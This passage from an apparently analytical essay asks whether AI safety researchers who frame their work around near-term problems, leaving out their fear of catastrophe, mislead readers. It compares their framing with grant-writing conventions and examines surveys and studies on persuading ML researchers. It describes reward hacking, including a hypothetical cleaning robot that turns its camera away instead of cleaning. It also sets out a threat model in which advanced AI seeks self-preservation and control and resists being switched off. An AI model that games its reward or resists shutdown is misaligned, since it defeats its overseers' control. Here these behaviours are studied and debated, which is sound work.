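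The NINDS figures also do not separate changes in how scientists describe their research from changes in the research itself. A scientist who studies how healthy neurons release a chemical signal could move a project into the disease-related category by giving epilepsy as the main reason for it, without changing an experiment. Another might drop the project and study epileptic tissue instead. Lauer's *Absolute and Relative Declines in National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funded Basic Science Publications* (2025) suggests that more than the wording of applications changed across NIH as a whole. Among the over 2.2 million papers it analysed, the share reporting basic science fell from nearly 60 per cent in 1990 to 24 per cent in 2024.

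Scientists might propose more basic research if they were under less pressure to specify an outcome. Most applicants for a standard NINDS project grant must set out specific aims, and about 30 per cent of those grants from 2018 to 2022 were for purely basic research. A smaller NINDS scheme supports a laboratory for up to eight years without specific aims, and 52 per cent of its grants were for purely basic research. But the difference may be due to who applies, since NINDS noted that clinical researchers seldom use the smaller scheme. NINDS also made only about 14 of these awards a year and chose them partly on the applicant's track record.

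NIH rewrote its instructions for the "Public Health Relevance" statement in applications so that applicants would not think every project had to promise an immediate benefit to health. NINDS also set aside $5 million a year from 2016 to 2022 for purely basic projects that had narrowly missed the usual cut-off. That paid for about 12 to 15 extra grants a year, out of an average of nearly 900, so it could hardly have changed the overall share of such projects much.

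The Society for Neuroscience's president was more worried about audiences outside science. The column describes conversations with legislators, officials and journalists who thought that scientists already had most of the knowledge they needed for new treatments. These listeners did not know how to discount a scientist's talk of cures. The president found it uncomfortable to correct them, and admitted that it was easiest to leave their beliefs alone, but thought this would create false hope and push scientists towards premature projects, which would slow the search for treatments.

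### Exaggerated impact

For some years, Britain's research councils required every application to include a summary of the project's likely impact and a "Pathways to Impact" statement about how the researchers would bring it about. *Selling Impact* (2016) describes these as places where researchers specify their impact, "or perhaps more realistically, speculate" about it.

*Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) summarised interviews in which academics in the UK and Australia described exaggeration in impact statements. The full study, *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, takes its title from the choice they faced. Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, found that a sense of responsibility also drew academics to work on impact. But it concluded that an increasingly competitive environment can damage their integrity,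 and that the effects cross disciplines and national borders.

Interviews record only how academics talk about their applications, so they do not establish how many applications contained a false statement. People who resent a form may also overstate how much nonsense they write on it. Even so, grant writing is a poor example to use in a defence of honesty, because the defender wants a practice that scientists regard as harmless, and the scientists who follow this one do not describe it that way.

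A practice that everyone sees through can still do harm. Suppose reviewers know that applicants usually claim twice the benefits they expect, so they halve every figure. They judge the average application correctly, but an applicant who reports the true figure gets half the credit he deserves. Something similar could happen in AI safety if readers came to assume that every paper on robustness conceals a fear of extinction. An engineer who only wanted to build a better speech recogniser would then have to convince them that she had no other motive.

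British funders later dropped the requirement. *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?* (Watermeyer, 2020) responded in January 2020 to plans by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, to abandon the pathways statements. The conventions that scientists follow are not fixed, because funders can change them when they dislike the results.

The impact statements also differ from near-term framing. British and Australian academics exaggerated future benefits because funders asked for them, whereas Amodei and colleagues mostly left the distant future in the background. If the usual pressure is to promise more, an author who promises less has departed from the convention, and perhaps improved on it. The closer comparison is with a neuroscientist who wants to know how neurons work but writes about epilepsy. She too gives the reason she expects her reader to value instead of the one that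 motivates her.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

In one AI programme, the published aims of a public funder can be compared with those of its private partner. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for university research, invited proposals on systems with machine learning components. Its formal call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was for research that would keep such systems safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. The examples came from healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous systems.

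Besides crashes and wrong predictions, NSF listed "silent failures", such as a system that reports unjustified confidence on data unlike its training data, or one that competently achieves an objective nobody intended. These closely resemble distribution shift and reward hacking, described in terms an aviation engineer would accept. NSF wanted better ways to monitor systems for unexpected hazards and, in some cases, to inspect the internal logic of trained models. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which their guarantees would hold, and test them rigorously.

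NSF excluded work that would make systems safer only as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on a standard task, so researchers could not simply relabel existing projects. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, although "Unsolved Problems" had treated that as part of robustness. NSF's description of the programme does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence.

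The co-funders were easy to see. The logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a private foundation, appear near the top of the call, and NSF wrote that the programme built on "the joint goals" of the three organisations. NSF barred the partners' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The programme description did not explain why Open Philanthropy was interested in the subject, but Open Philanthropy did so on its own website, where it placed the grant in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

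NSF planned to spend $20 million over two financial years. It offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects lasting up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for larger ones lasting up to four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total. In the first round, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects and again named both partners.

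The projects look like ordinary engineering. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems under changing conditions, a team at Virginia would stress-test autonomous vehicle software with rare scenarios, and a Princeton group would build a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to act unsafely. Two of the 11 projects dealt with programs that generate text or other sequences. The Harvard project was called "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", so at least one successful team mentioned the long term in its title. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), which introduced a University of Pennsylvania project to the public, opened with the spread of AI products since the release of ChatGPT.

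A critic would have trouble calling this offer insincere, since the funders advertised certain problems and paid people to work on them. Here a grant-maker worried about advanced AI gave scientists money without asking them to agree with it, whereas the usual accusation of bait-and-switch is that people worried about extinction get support from scientists who do not share the worry.

The arrangement did better on disclosure than the forum post by Hendrycks and his co-author. An academic reading "Unsolved Problems" had no particular reason to visit a site about effective altruism. An applicant to NSF saw the co-funder's name at the top of the call, and somebody about to write a 15-page project description for up to $1.5 million has good reason to look up who is paying. After the awards, the abstract of one project that tests its methods on small autonomous vehicles still named the partnership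 with Open Philanthropy, according to the copy in the grants database GrantEngine.

Naming a partner does not disclose its motives, however. Applicants could learn from the phrase "joint goals" that the partners agreed about something, but not where they might disagree. A researcher who thought talk of AI catastrophe was harmful might have wanted to know that before lending her university's reputation to the programme. NSF could have told her in one sentence, and it is hard to see how this would have harmed a programme that was already funded.

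### What readers can discount

The defender is right that a universal convention makes silence less misleading. Suppose a professor believes that two in every hundred authors who write about distribution shift are mainly worried about extinction. If such authors never mention the worry, her estimate should stay at two in a hundred when she reads a paper that doesn't mention it. Now suppose half of the worried authors do mention it. Of every hundred papers, 99 are now silent, and only one of those comes from a worried author, so she should lower her estimate for a silent paper to one in 99.

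Under the universal convention, then, the paper has not given the professor a false belief or corrected one she already had. If the true figure is 30 in a hundred, she was badly wrong before she read the paper and still is. Whether an author has a duty to correct her depends partly on what counts as misleading someone.

Readers who know the convention also assume that an author probably has larger hopes, but they have to guess what those are, and they guess the usual ones. Reviewers of the worm study would guess that the biologist hopes to improve human health, and they would be right. In 2016 a reader of a paper about confident errors in speech recognition might reasonably have guessed that the authors hoped to sell reliable speech recognisers or make cars safer. Experience with other papers would have made the reader more confident in that guess without making it more accurate.

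Once some researchers write openly about extinction, as Critch and Krueger did in 2020, readers also have more reason to think that those who don't mention it are not thinking about it. An author who followed convention by leaving it out in 2016, and used the same wording several years later, could therefore have misled more people the second time.

### A distant application or the main reason

Critics of AI safety think its authors left out their main purpose, whereas the worm biologist left out only a hope. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the researcher would continue the work if the distant possibility were ruled out. A chemist who improves batteries may dream of electric airliners, but she would carry on if somebody proved that such aircraft could never fly, because better batteries are useful on the ground. Suppose an AI researcher became convinced that no machine would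 ever escape human control. If he would then switch to working on pandemics and leave distribution shift to the people who build speech recognisers, his main reason for studying it was to prevent a catastrophe.

Very few authors have answered that question in print, and many may have had both reasons. Someone can care about both hospital software and human extinction, and be glad that one research project helps with both. The forum post by Hendrycks and his co-author shows that existential risk affected how they ranked the problems, but it doesn't show that they would have dropped the problems if they hadn't been concerned about that risk.

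The difference matters most when the work could go in two directions. A new method might, for example, make medical software much more reliable but be useless against a system that deceives its operators. A researcher who cares mainly about hospitals will want to develop it, while one who cares mainly about catastrophe will want to try something else, perhaps something with no use in a hospital for 20 years. A funder paying for a three-year project with specified results can largely ignore this, but a department deciding whether to hire someone for 30 years has to take it into account.

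Motives can also matter to a funder even when the experiments are identical. The NINDS staff sorted grants partly by their primary rationale, and Landis used those categories to judge whether the institute's portfolio was out of balance. Each scientist who wrote about epilepsy but cared only about normal neurons made the figures a slightly less reliable guide to what scientists wanted to study. An agency trying to find out how much of its AI budget goes towards preventing catastrophe would have the same difficulty if the applicants all wrote about self-driving cars.

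The conventions don't force an applicant to be silent, either. NSF proposals must contain a "Broader Impacts" section, where a researcher could mention a long-term purpose in a sentence or two. Amodei and colleagues included such a sentence in their paper. A shortage of space therefore explains why an author would not argue at length that extinction is possible, but not why an author would not mention it.

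The biologist and the AI researcher may also have different reasons for their silence. The biologist leaves out ageing because it wouldn't help reviewers judge her experiment, and she would happily discuss it if one of them asked her at a conference. The remark by Hendrycks and his co-author about receptiveness was based partly on what readers would find useful and partly on what they might object to. The biologist's example supports the first reason but offers little support for the second.

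The neuroscientist who writes about epilepsy remains the defender's best precedent, because she may well have left out her main reason. Landis did not accuse such people of fraud, but treated the trend as a misunderstanding and told them they could be open about basic research. If a neuroscientist deserves that response, it would be unfair to use the word "bait-and-switch" only for AI researchers who do the same thing, although Landis did want the neuroscientists to stop.

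## The reply that unfamiliar arguments must be explained in stages

The biologist with the worm protein could mention ageing in one sentence, because every reviewer knows what ageing is and why someone might want to slow it. An AI researcher who adds one sentence about human extinction to a paper on reward hacking gives readers a conclusion without the argument for it. A defender of near-term framing can say that this teaches readers nothing, and that those who have never heard the argument will assume there isn't one, decide the author is a crank, and be less willing to listen next time.

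The defender instead appeals to staged explanation, in which each step of an argument builds on what the listener has already accepted. On this view, the cleaning robot example is the first step of an honest argument, and the author left out the last step because readers could not yet judge it.

### Inferential distance

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion being argued for. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that missing concepts add to it as well. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people systematically underestimate this distance. He traced the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200, without writing, and shared much the same background knowledge. Explanations rarely needed more than one new concept. Someone who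 found a new oasis, for example, had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water.

Yudkowsky thought that people still expect claims to need little explanation. Speakers go back one step from their conclusion when the listener needs them to go back two or more. Listeners expect to see the support for a claim at once, and when they don't, they conclude that the speaker is lying or foolish. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this argument powerful because physics from Newton to Einstein has taught physicists to value simple theories. Someone without that training finds it only mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist is so sure, and the biologist then decides that non-scientists are idiots.

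Something similar could happen if a speaker told a machine learning conference that a superintelligent AI would resist being switched off. If asked why, the speaker might answer that the AI couldn't achieve its goal if it were off. The speaker would think this was a complete explanation, but it would sound like the plot of a film to a listener who trains programs to label photographs and has never worked with one that has plans.

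Yudkowsky's evolutionary story is speculative, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that speakers can use the idea to excuse any failure to persuade. If a listener rejects the conclusion, the speaker can always say that the explanation didn't begin far enough back, even though the listener may have followed every step and found a mistake in one of them. Yudkowsky's example makes this possibility easy to miss, because the biologist in it is right about evolution.

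Some of his advice is also hard to reconcile with disclosure. He warned speakers not to show more confidence in an argument than the audience would find justified at that point. He also told them not to hint that they were a dozen steps ahead, since the audience would think them condescending. A researcher who followed this advice when presenting reward hacking would conceal how much further the argument was meant to go. It may still be good advice for a lecture on evolution, which anyone can look up.

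### From a gamed score to a catastrophe

The argument about AI starts from reward hacking, which most machine learning researchers accept as a real problem. The argument then takes at least five more steps to reach a catastrophe, and a researcher could reject any of them.

1. The fault survives progress, so that very capable systems also game the measures people give them. A researcher might reply that engineers will find such faults in testing and fix them, as they do with other software.
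2. People build AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. A researcher might think this impossible, or too distant to matter.
3. Such AI pursues goals of its own over long periods. A researcher might expect it to remain a tool that does nothing until someone uses it.
4. An AI with a faulty goal tries to protect itself and gain control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve that way. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A sceptic might answer that designers can choose objectives that give an AI no such incentive.
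5. People fail to stop the AI before it does catastrophic damage. The obvious objection is that they would switch it off.

These objections are not unusual. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning training or experience, most of them academics. On the second step, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On the third step, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals. Fifty-one per cent thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

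Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and opinions about AGI timelines quickly go out of date. The answers also don't form a neat sequence in which each view leads to the next. Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. Someone can consistently hold both views, since a danger may be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

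The chance that all five steps hold is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If a researcher gives each step a probability of 0.8, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If she gives each step 0.95, it is about 0.77. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the danger, but they show how small differences at each step can make a large difference to the result.

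The arithmetic gives the defender a good reason to explain the steps separately. A researcher who heard only the conclusion might have given it a probability of one in a thousand. If she then considers the five steps in turn and gives each a probability of 0.8, the conclusion comes to about 0.33, so her first estimate was too low by a factor of more than 300. Taking the steps separately can also show where two people disagree. If one of them gives four steps 0.95 and the remaining step 0.05, he ends up at about 0.04, and discussing the other four would waste time.

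The defender should worry about the same arithmetic. A listener who gives each of five steps a probability of 0.8 may end up convinced, although by her own figures the conclusion has only about a one-in-three chance of being true. If she gave each step 0.6, she would still think each one more likely true than false, but the conclusion's probability would be only 0.08. She would have to average about 0.87 for the conclusion to be as likely as not. If she met the steps over several years, in a paper, then a workshop, then a conversation, she would probably never multiply the probabilities. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be a very good reason to act, but she ought to know that she has accepted that probability and not a higher one.

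Multiplication can also make the danger look too small. The probability at each step assumes that the earlier steps hold, and someone who doubts those steps will find that hard to imagine. A researcher might judge the third step by thinking of today's image classifiers, when it concerns a machine that outperforms people in most fields. A critic can also divide the argument into 20 steps, assign each a cautious probability and get a product close to zero. That product covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as people using AI to do harm on purpose.

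### What machine learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) reports a small pilot study by Vael Gates, who interviews AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and Collin Burns. About 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, read or watched eight introductions to AI risk. They rated each from one to seven on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

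Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts "More is Different for AI" came first on the three ratings combined. Gates's own talk on what AI researchers think came second, followed by pieces by Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods came seventh. Joe Carlsmith's talk, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", came last. In written comments, participants repeatedly asked for work written by AI researchers and for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fears.

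Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tended to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and concluded that such favourites might not work well on machine learning researchers. They wanted more short technical introductions, and more collections of problems that researchers could start on immediately. "Concrete Problems" and "Unsolved Problems" are both such collections, but the pilot tested neither. One commenter wondered how "Unsolved Problems" would have done.

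Other commenters objected that the study had measured the wrong thing. One pointed out that Steinhardt made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment, so a sceptic would find little to dispute in his posts. Another noted that an article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could have won. The ratings measured whether readers enjoyed a piece and agreed with it, but not whether they understood the argument for catastrophe any better afterwards. Several people suggested asking how much each piece had changed readers' minds. If the researchers liked Steinhardt best because he stopped at the early steps, the pilot is evidence that those steps are pleasant to read, but not that they help people to judge the later ones, which is what the defender needs to show.

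Gates's talk came second even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, which complicates this objection. It may have been popular because it reported the opinions of other machine learning researchers, including their objections. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey, although Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise.

The design also allows other explanations. Everyone read the pieces in the same prescribed order, so Carlsmith's may have affected how they responded to the later ones. Readers could also see who wrote each piece, and those who had asked to hear from AI researchers may have rated a piece lower because its author was a philosopher. The gap between the top two was small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one commenter calculated that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29 per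 cent of the time if readers liked the two equally.

Another commenter saw a "risky presupposition" behind the study that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter thought it worth finding out why knowledgeable researchers had different priorities. In reply, Gates pointed to a larger project that had asked them.

### Whether explanation changes minds

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments for concern about advanced AI and then discussed the researchers' views of them. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which resembles the first step above. Another was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is close to the fourth step.

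Gates wrote to most of them five or six months later and gave the results in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Of 86 people contacted, 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to take some new action at work. None of the 15 per cent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

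These numbers are encouraging for anyone who thinks explanation works, but they rest on self-report. The emailed question, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who came away surer that the fears were silly could truthfully have answered yes. The question also came from the person who had spent an hour talking to them, which may have encouraged some to say yes out of politeness. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the interview. People who said at the time that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect later, which suggests they answered consistently, but both answers were self-reported.

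The interviews offer only partial support for near-term framing. Researchers who considered alignment work wanted specific problems close to their existing skills, which is a good reason to write papers like "Concrete Problems". But Gates also found that believing AGI would happen was roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. That belief is the second step in the chain, and the paper's cleaning robot examples don't support it, since a reader could accept them all and still think human-level machines were 300 years away.

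Gates also told the researchers about the later steps in the first conversation, and nearly all of those contacted still answered an email months afterwards. This supports explaining the steps, but not postponing the conclusion. A defender can fairly reply that an hour of conversation, unlike a paper, lets a listener raise objections, and that people who agree to such an interview are probably more open-minded than the average reviewer.

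Newer studies are less encouraging. In the survey described above, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

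Field suggested that experts hold stable worldviews that resist new arguments. That may be true, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The readings were also meant to take less than five minutes, and Yudkowsky would hardly expect anyone to cross a long inferential distance in that time.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 allowed more time. Soares, who argues for speaking bluntly about extinction, gave a 13-minute talk on his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction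 or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

| How much attendees had heard about the subject | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

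So hearing the conclusion on the first evening did not put newcomers off. But they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already far higher than that of AI researchers in an earlier survey. Probably few of them were the kind of machine learning researchers who would walk out. The study also had no comparison group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to report more worry.

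The pattern in the table fits the idea of inferential distance, since the people who knew least had the most steps to learn. It also fits the possibility that any competent speaker can easily move people who have heard little about a subject, because they have also heard few objections to it. Both experts who changed their answers lowered them, but two people are too few to show a trend.

People can also go on disagreeing after a great deal of explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12 per cent. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) report in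 *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* that extensive exposure to the other side's arguments did not change beliefs dramatically.

In the illustrative five-step chain, an average probability of about 0.72 for each step would produce the concerned group's figure, and 0.26 would produce the sceptics'. Alternatively, the sceptics could agree with the concerned group about four steps and consider the fifth almost impossible. Either way, the sceptics had heard the steps and still didn't accept the argument. Missing steps may explain why someone new to the argument finds it absurd, but they can't explain all the disagreement among people who know it well.

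### Steering people towards a topic

The pilot study also started an argument about whether gentle introductions are manipulative. One commenter defended presenting an argument as uncontroversially as possible, so that it fits a person's existing views and then starts to imply things they hadn't considered. The commenter thought someone introduced to the topic this way might be more receptive to the case for existential risk a year later, or might even work it out unaided, and that it was better to get people thinking about a topic than to push them towards a conclusion. The comment originally included the word "propaganda", which the commenter later agreed to remove because it gave the wrong impression.

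This frightened a second commenter, who wanted people to choose arguments for their truth and not for their power to convince. The commenter called the method "incredibly symmetric", meaning that it would work equally well for a false conclusion. The first commenter replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that they would be happy for a sceptic to use the same method on them. They argued that if everyone used it, the most truthful arguments should win, and that suggesting a topic leaves listeners free to discover that whoever suggested it was wrong. The second commenter felt much more comfortable after this explanation.

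A third commenter then took the position the second had feared. They wrote that time might be too short for a rule of truthfulness, in which case people should use whichever arguments were most convincing. The first commenter rejected this. The second thought it would also fail in practice, because someone convinced by arguments made without regard for truth would be unlikely to do useful research, and a movement that recruited such people would end up reasoning badly.

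The first commenter's offer to accept the same treatment is a fair test, but it is easier to pass for someone who knows that another person is trying to persuade them. Someone who worries about extinction can guess what a sceptic wants them to conclude from an essay, but a machine learning researcher reading about a cleaning robot in 2016 had less reason to suspect that anyone wanted to persuade her of something further. She could also find mistakes only in the steps she had seen.

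Hendrycks described his own gradual approach when he commented on "Unsolved Problems" in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI alignment research. He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. They also kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead, to prevent "needless dismissiveness". He thought a community that ignored existing risks would be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety.

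This resembles staged explanation because the familiar risks come first, but Hendrycks did not plan to take readers through an argument. He wrote that he would try to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than with the philosophy of alignment. Someone who studies anomaly detection for those reasons may do excellent work without ever getting nearer to the fifth step. That hardly matters if the aim is useful research, but it is a serious problem for the defence that the conclusion can be left out because readers will be better able to judge it later.

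### Supplying the later steps

The defence therefore works only if the later steps are available and someone eventually gives them to the audience. A physics teacher who starts with Newton and says nothing about relativity isn't deceiving anyone, because students can see the next course on the syllabus. If the school had no next course, the teacher could not say that leaving out relativity was just a stage in teaching the subject.

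Much of the material on AI risk has been easy to find for years. Gates's project put 83 interview transcripts online with an interactive guide to the arguments and objections, according to its announcement, *"AI Risk Discussions" website*. Hendrycks connected the problems in "Unsolved Problems" to existential risk in both the newsletter and the forum post. A defender can therefore point out that the later stages of the explanation were public.

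The second half of the condition is harder to meet. The academics who read the paper had as little reason to look at the newsletter as at the forum. Unlike a lecturer's students, who return the next week, a paper's readers may never read anything else by its authors. Explaining an argument in stages across several publications works only if something in the first leads readers to the second. A sentence saying that the authors also worried about much larger failures, with a reference to the full argument, would have been enough.

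How soon readers need the rest of the argument depends on what the author wants from them. Someone repeating an experiment on reward hacking may never need it, but a student choosing a topic or a professor publicly supporting the field should hear it before committing. Some of these people would reject the argument at the second step and go elsewhere, and an author who claims to be explaining in stages has to give them that chance.

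## The reply that a problem is real whatever motivated its study

The professor who felt tricked by the papers on cleaning robots still thinks the failures they describe are real, and a defender can ask why she needs anything more. If a program trained to clean an office covers up the mess instead, it does so whether the person who trained it feared extinction, wanted to sell vacuum cleaners or needed a chapter for a thesis. This defender doesn't have to excuse the author's silence about motive by citing grant conventions or the length of the full argument, because the motive has no bearing on the result.

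On this view, rejecting the work because of its motive is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin instead of by the evidence for it.

### How an idea was found and why anyone should believe it

The defence draws on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named in 1938. The context of discovery covers how a scientist actually arrived at an idea, perhaps through a hunch, a quarrel or a nightmare. The context of justification covers the evidence and reasoning that support it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, writes that Reichenbach wanted to separate the real development of scientific theories from their rational reconstruction. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, gives Reichenbach's example of a physicist who finds a new theorem and, when she presents it to the public, rearranges her reasoning to show how the facts support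 it. Medawar complained that scientific papers misrepresent how scientists think, but Reichenbach's distinction explains why a reader often doesn't need to know how a scientist arrived at an idea.

Ward also reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction mattered in 1938 because it implied that nothing about the person who proposes a hypothesis, including being Jewish, affects its scientific validity. That ruled out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. What happened when governments judged experiments by who ran them should warn critics against doing the same.

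In a hypothetical case of reward hacking, a researcher reads Bostrom's book, is frightened by it, and looks for a program that cheats. She trains a simulated cleaning robot and rewards it whenever its camera shows no mess. In 40 of 50 training runs, the robot learns to turn the camera to the wall. Her reading, her fear and her decision to look for cheating belong to the context of discovery. The reward rule, the code and the recordings of the 50 runs belong to the context of justification, along with a comparison in which she measures the dirt directly and the robot cleans the floor. A sceptic who has never heard of Bostrom can run the code and count how often the robot turns the camera to the wall. Once he has tried to reproduce her result, neither her fear nor her sincerity should affect whether he believes it.

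The argument works best for a modest claim such as "this can happen", because one confirmed case is enough to prove it. It is weaker for claims about how often something happens, because the way the researcher searched affects what her result means. If she tried 200 reward rules and reported only the one that produced the most cheating, 40 out of 50 is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer would find.

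Philosophers have long disagreed about how sharply to separate discovery from justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that Francis Bacon expected a good procedure for reaching a conclusion to help establish it. The view that an idea's merit doesn't depend on how someone reached it became common only in the 19th century. *On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* summarises the views of Reichenbach's critics, who thought he underrated what the two have in common as parts of scientific knowledge. The defender can accept this, because readers of the robot experiment need to know about the 200 reward rules but not that a book about superintelligence prompted the search.

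### When an origin counts as evidence

German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the hazards of tobacco. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history. The philosopher Maarten Boudry tells the story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), and points out that this history gives no reason to doubt that smoking is harmful, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that it is.

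But Boudry thought that origins matter a good deal when such evidence is missing. People who use a Ouija board feel a cup move between letters and spell out words, and some conclude that a spirit is moving it. Psychologists have found that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing. This removes the main reason for thinking that a spirit moved the cup, though it doesn't prove that there are no ghosts.

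The reply works better as a defence of the robot experiment than of a forecast that a superintelligent machine will cause extinction, because anyone with the code can check the experiment by repeating it, and the forecast can't be checked that way. It may be fair for a sceptic to ask how AI safety researchers came to expect catastrophe, especially if he finds that they rely heavily on each other's judgement.

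Even then, he would need more than a suspicious origin to show that the forecast was false. Klement (2002) gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* The toy is right about half the time, so learning that someone got a belief from it is no reason to believe the opposite. A critic could infer that a belief is false from its origin only if the source were usually wrong, and such sources are rare.

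Klement showed that a belief's origins can matter in a more limited way. If an argument relies on people believing a claim, a critic can answer it by explaining the belief in another way. Suppose a defender says that reward hacking must be serious because so many intelligent people worry about it. A critic can fairly reply that they worry because they have all read the same books. Reward hacking may still be serious, but the defender can no longer use that argument to show it.

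A defender who tells critics to ignore an author's motives can't also ask them to be impressed by the author's reputation. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* called for people to judge an argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent", and questioned how far experts deserve special trust about a coming apocalypse.

The motives behind a study matter less as independent evidence accumulates, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks a claimed failure is as likely as not to be real. A disinterested laboratory would report it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent if it weren't, so its report should make her 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent, confident that it is real. A laboratory eager to find failures might report it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 40 per cent if it weren't, so its report should make her only about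 69 per cent confident. If a disinterested laboratory then independently repeats the experiment and gets the same result, her confidence should rise to about 98 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second.

Ward reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thought a claim's origin could justify examining it more carefully but could not refute it. His example was researchers who take money from a drug company and publish results that favour its product. Their funding gives readers a reason to check the methods, but the results may still be correct. He wanted critics to use arguments from origin case by case and not to dismiss whole research traditions with them.

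### What sponsors change in drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how results vary with funding. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* describes a 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.21 to 1.44. A 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. But of 11 studies of surgical research, only five found a significant association.

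The industry-funded trials in the 2012 review did not have a higher risk of bias in their methods. One possible explanation for the difference the review found was that the researchers drew conclusions the data did not justify. Similarly, the researcher with the simulated robot could run a flawless experiment and then write that all advanced AI would deceive its owners. The researcher's fear of AI would be a sensible reason to reread that conclusion, but not to dismiss the recordings.

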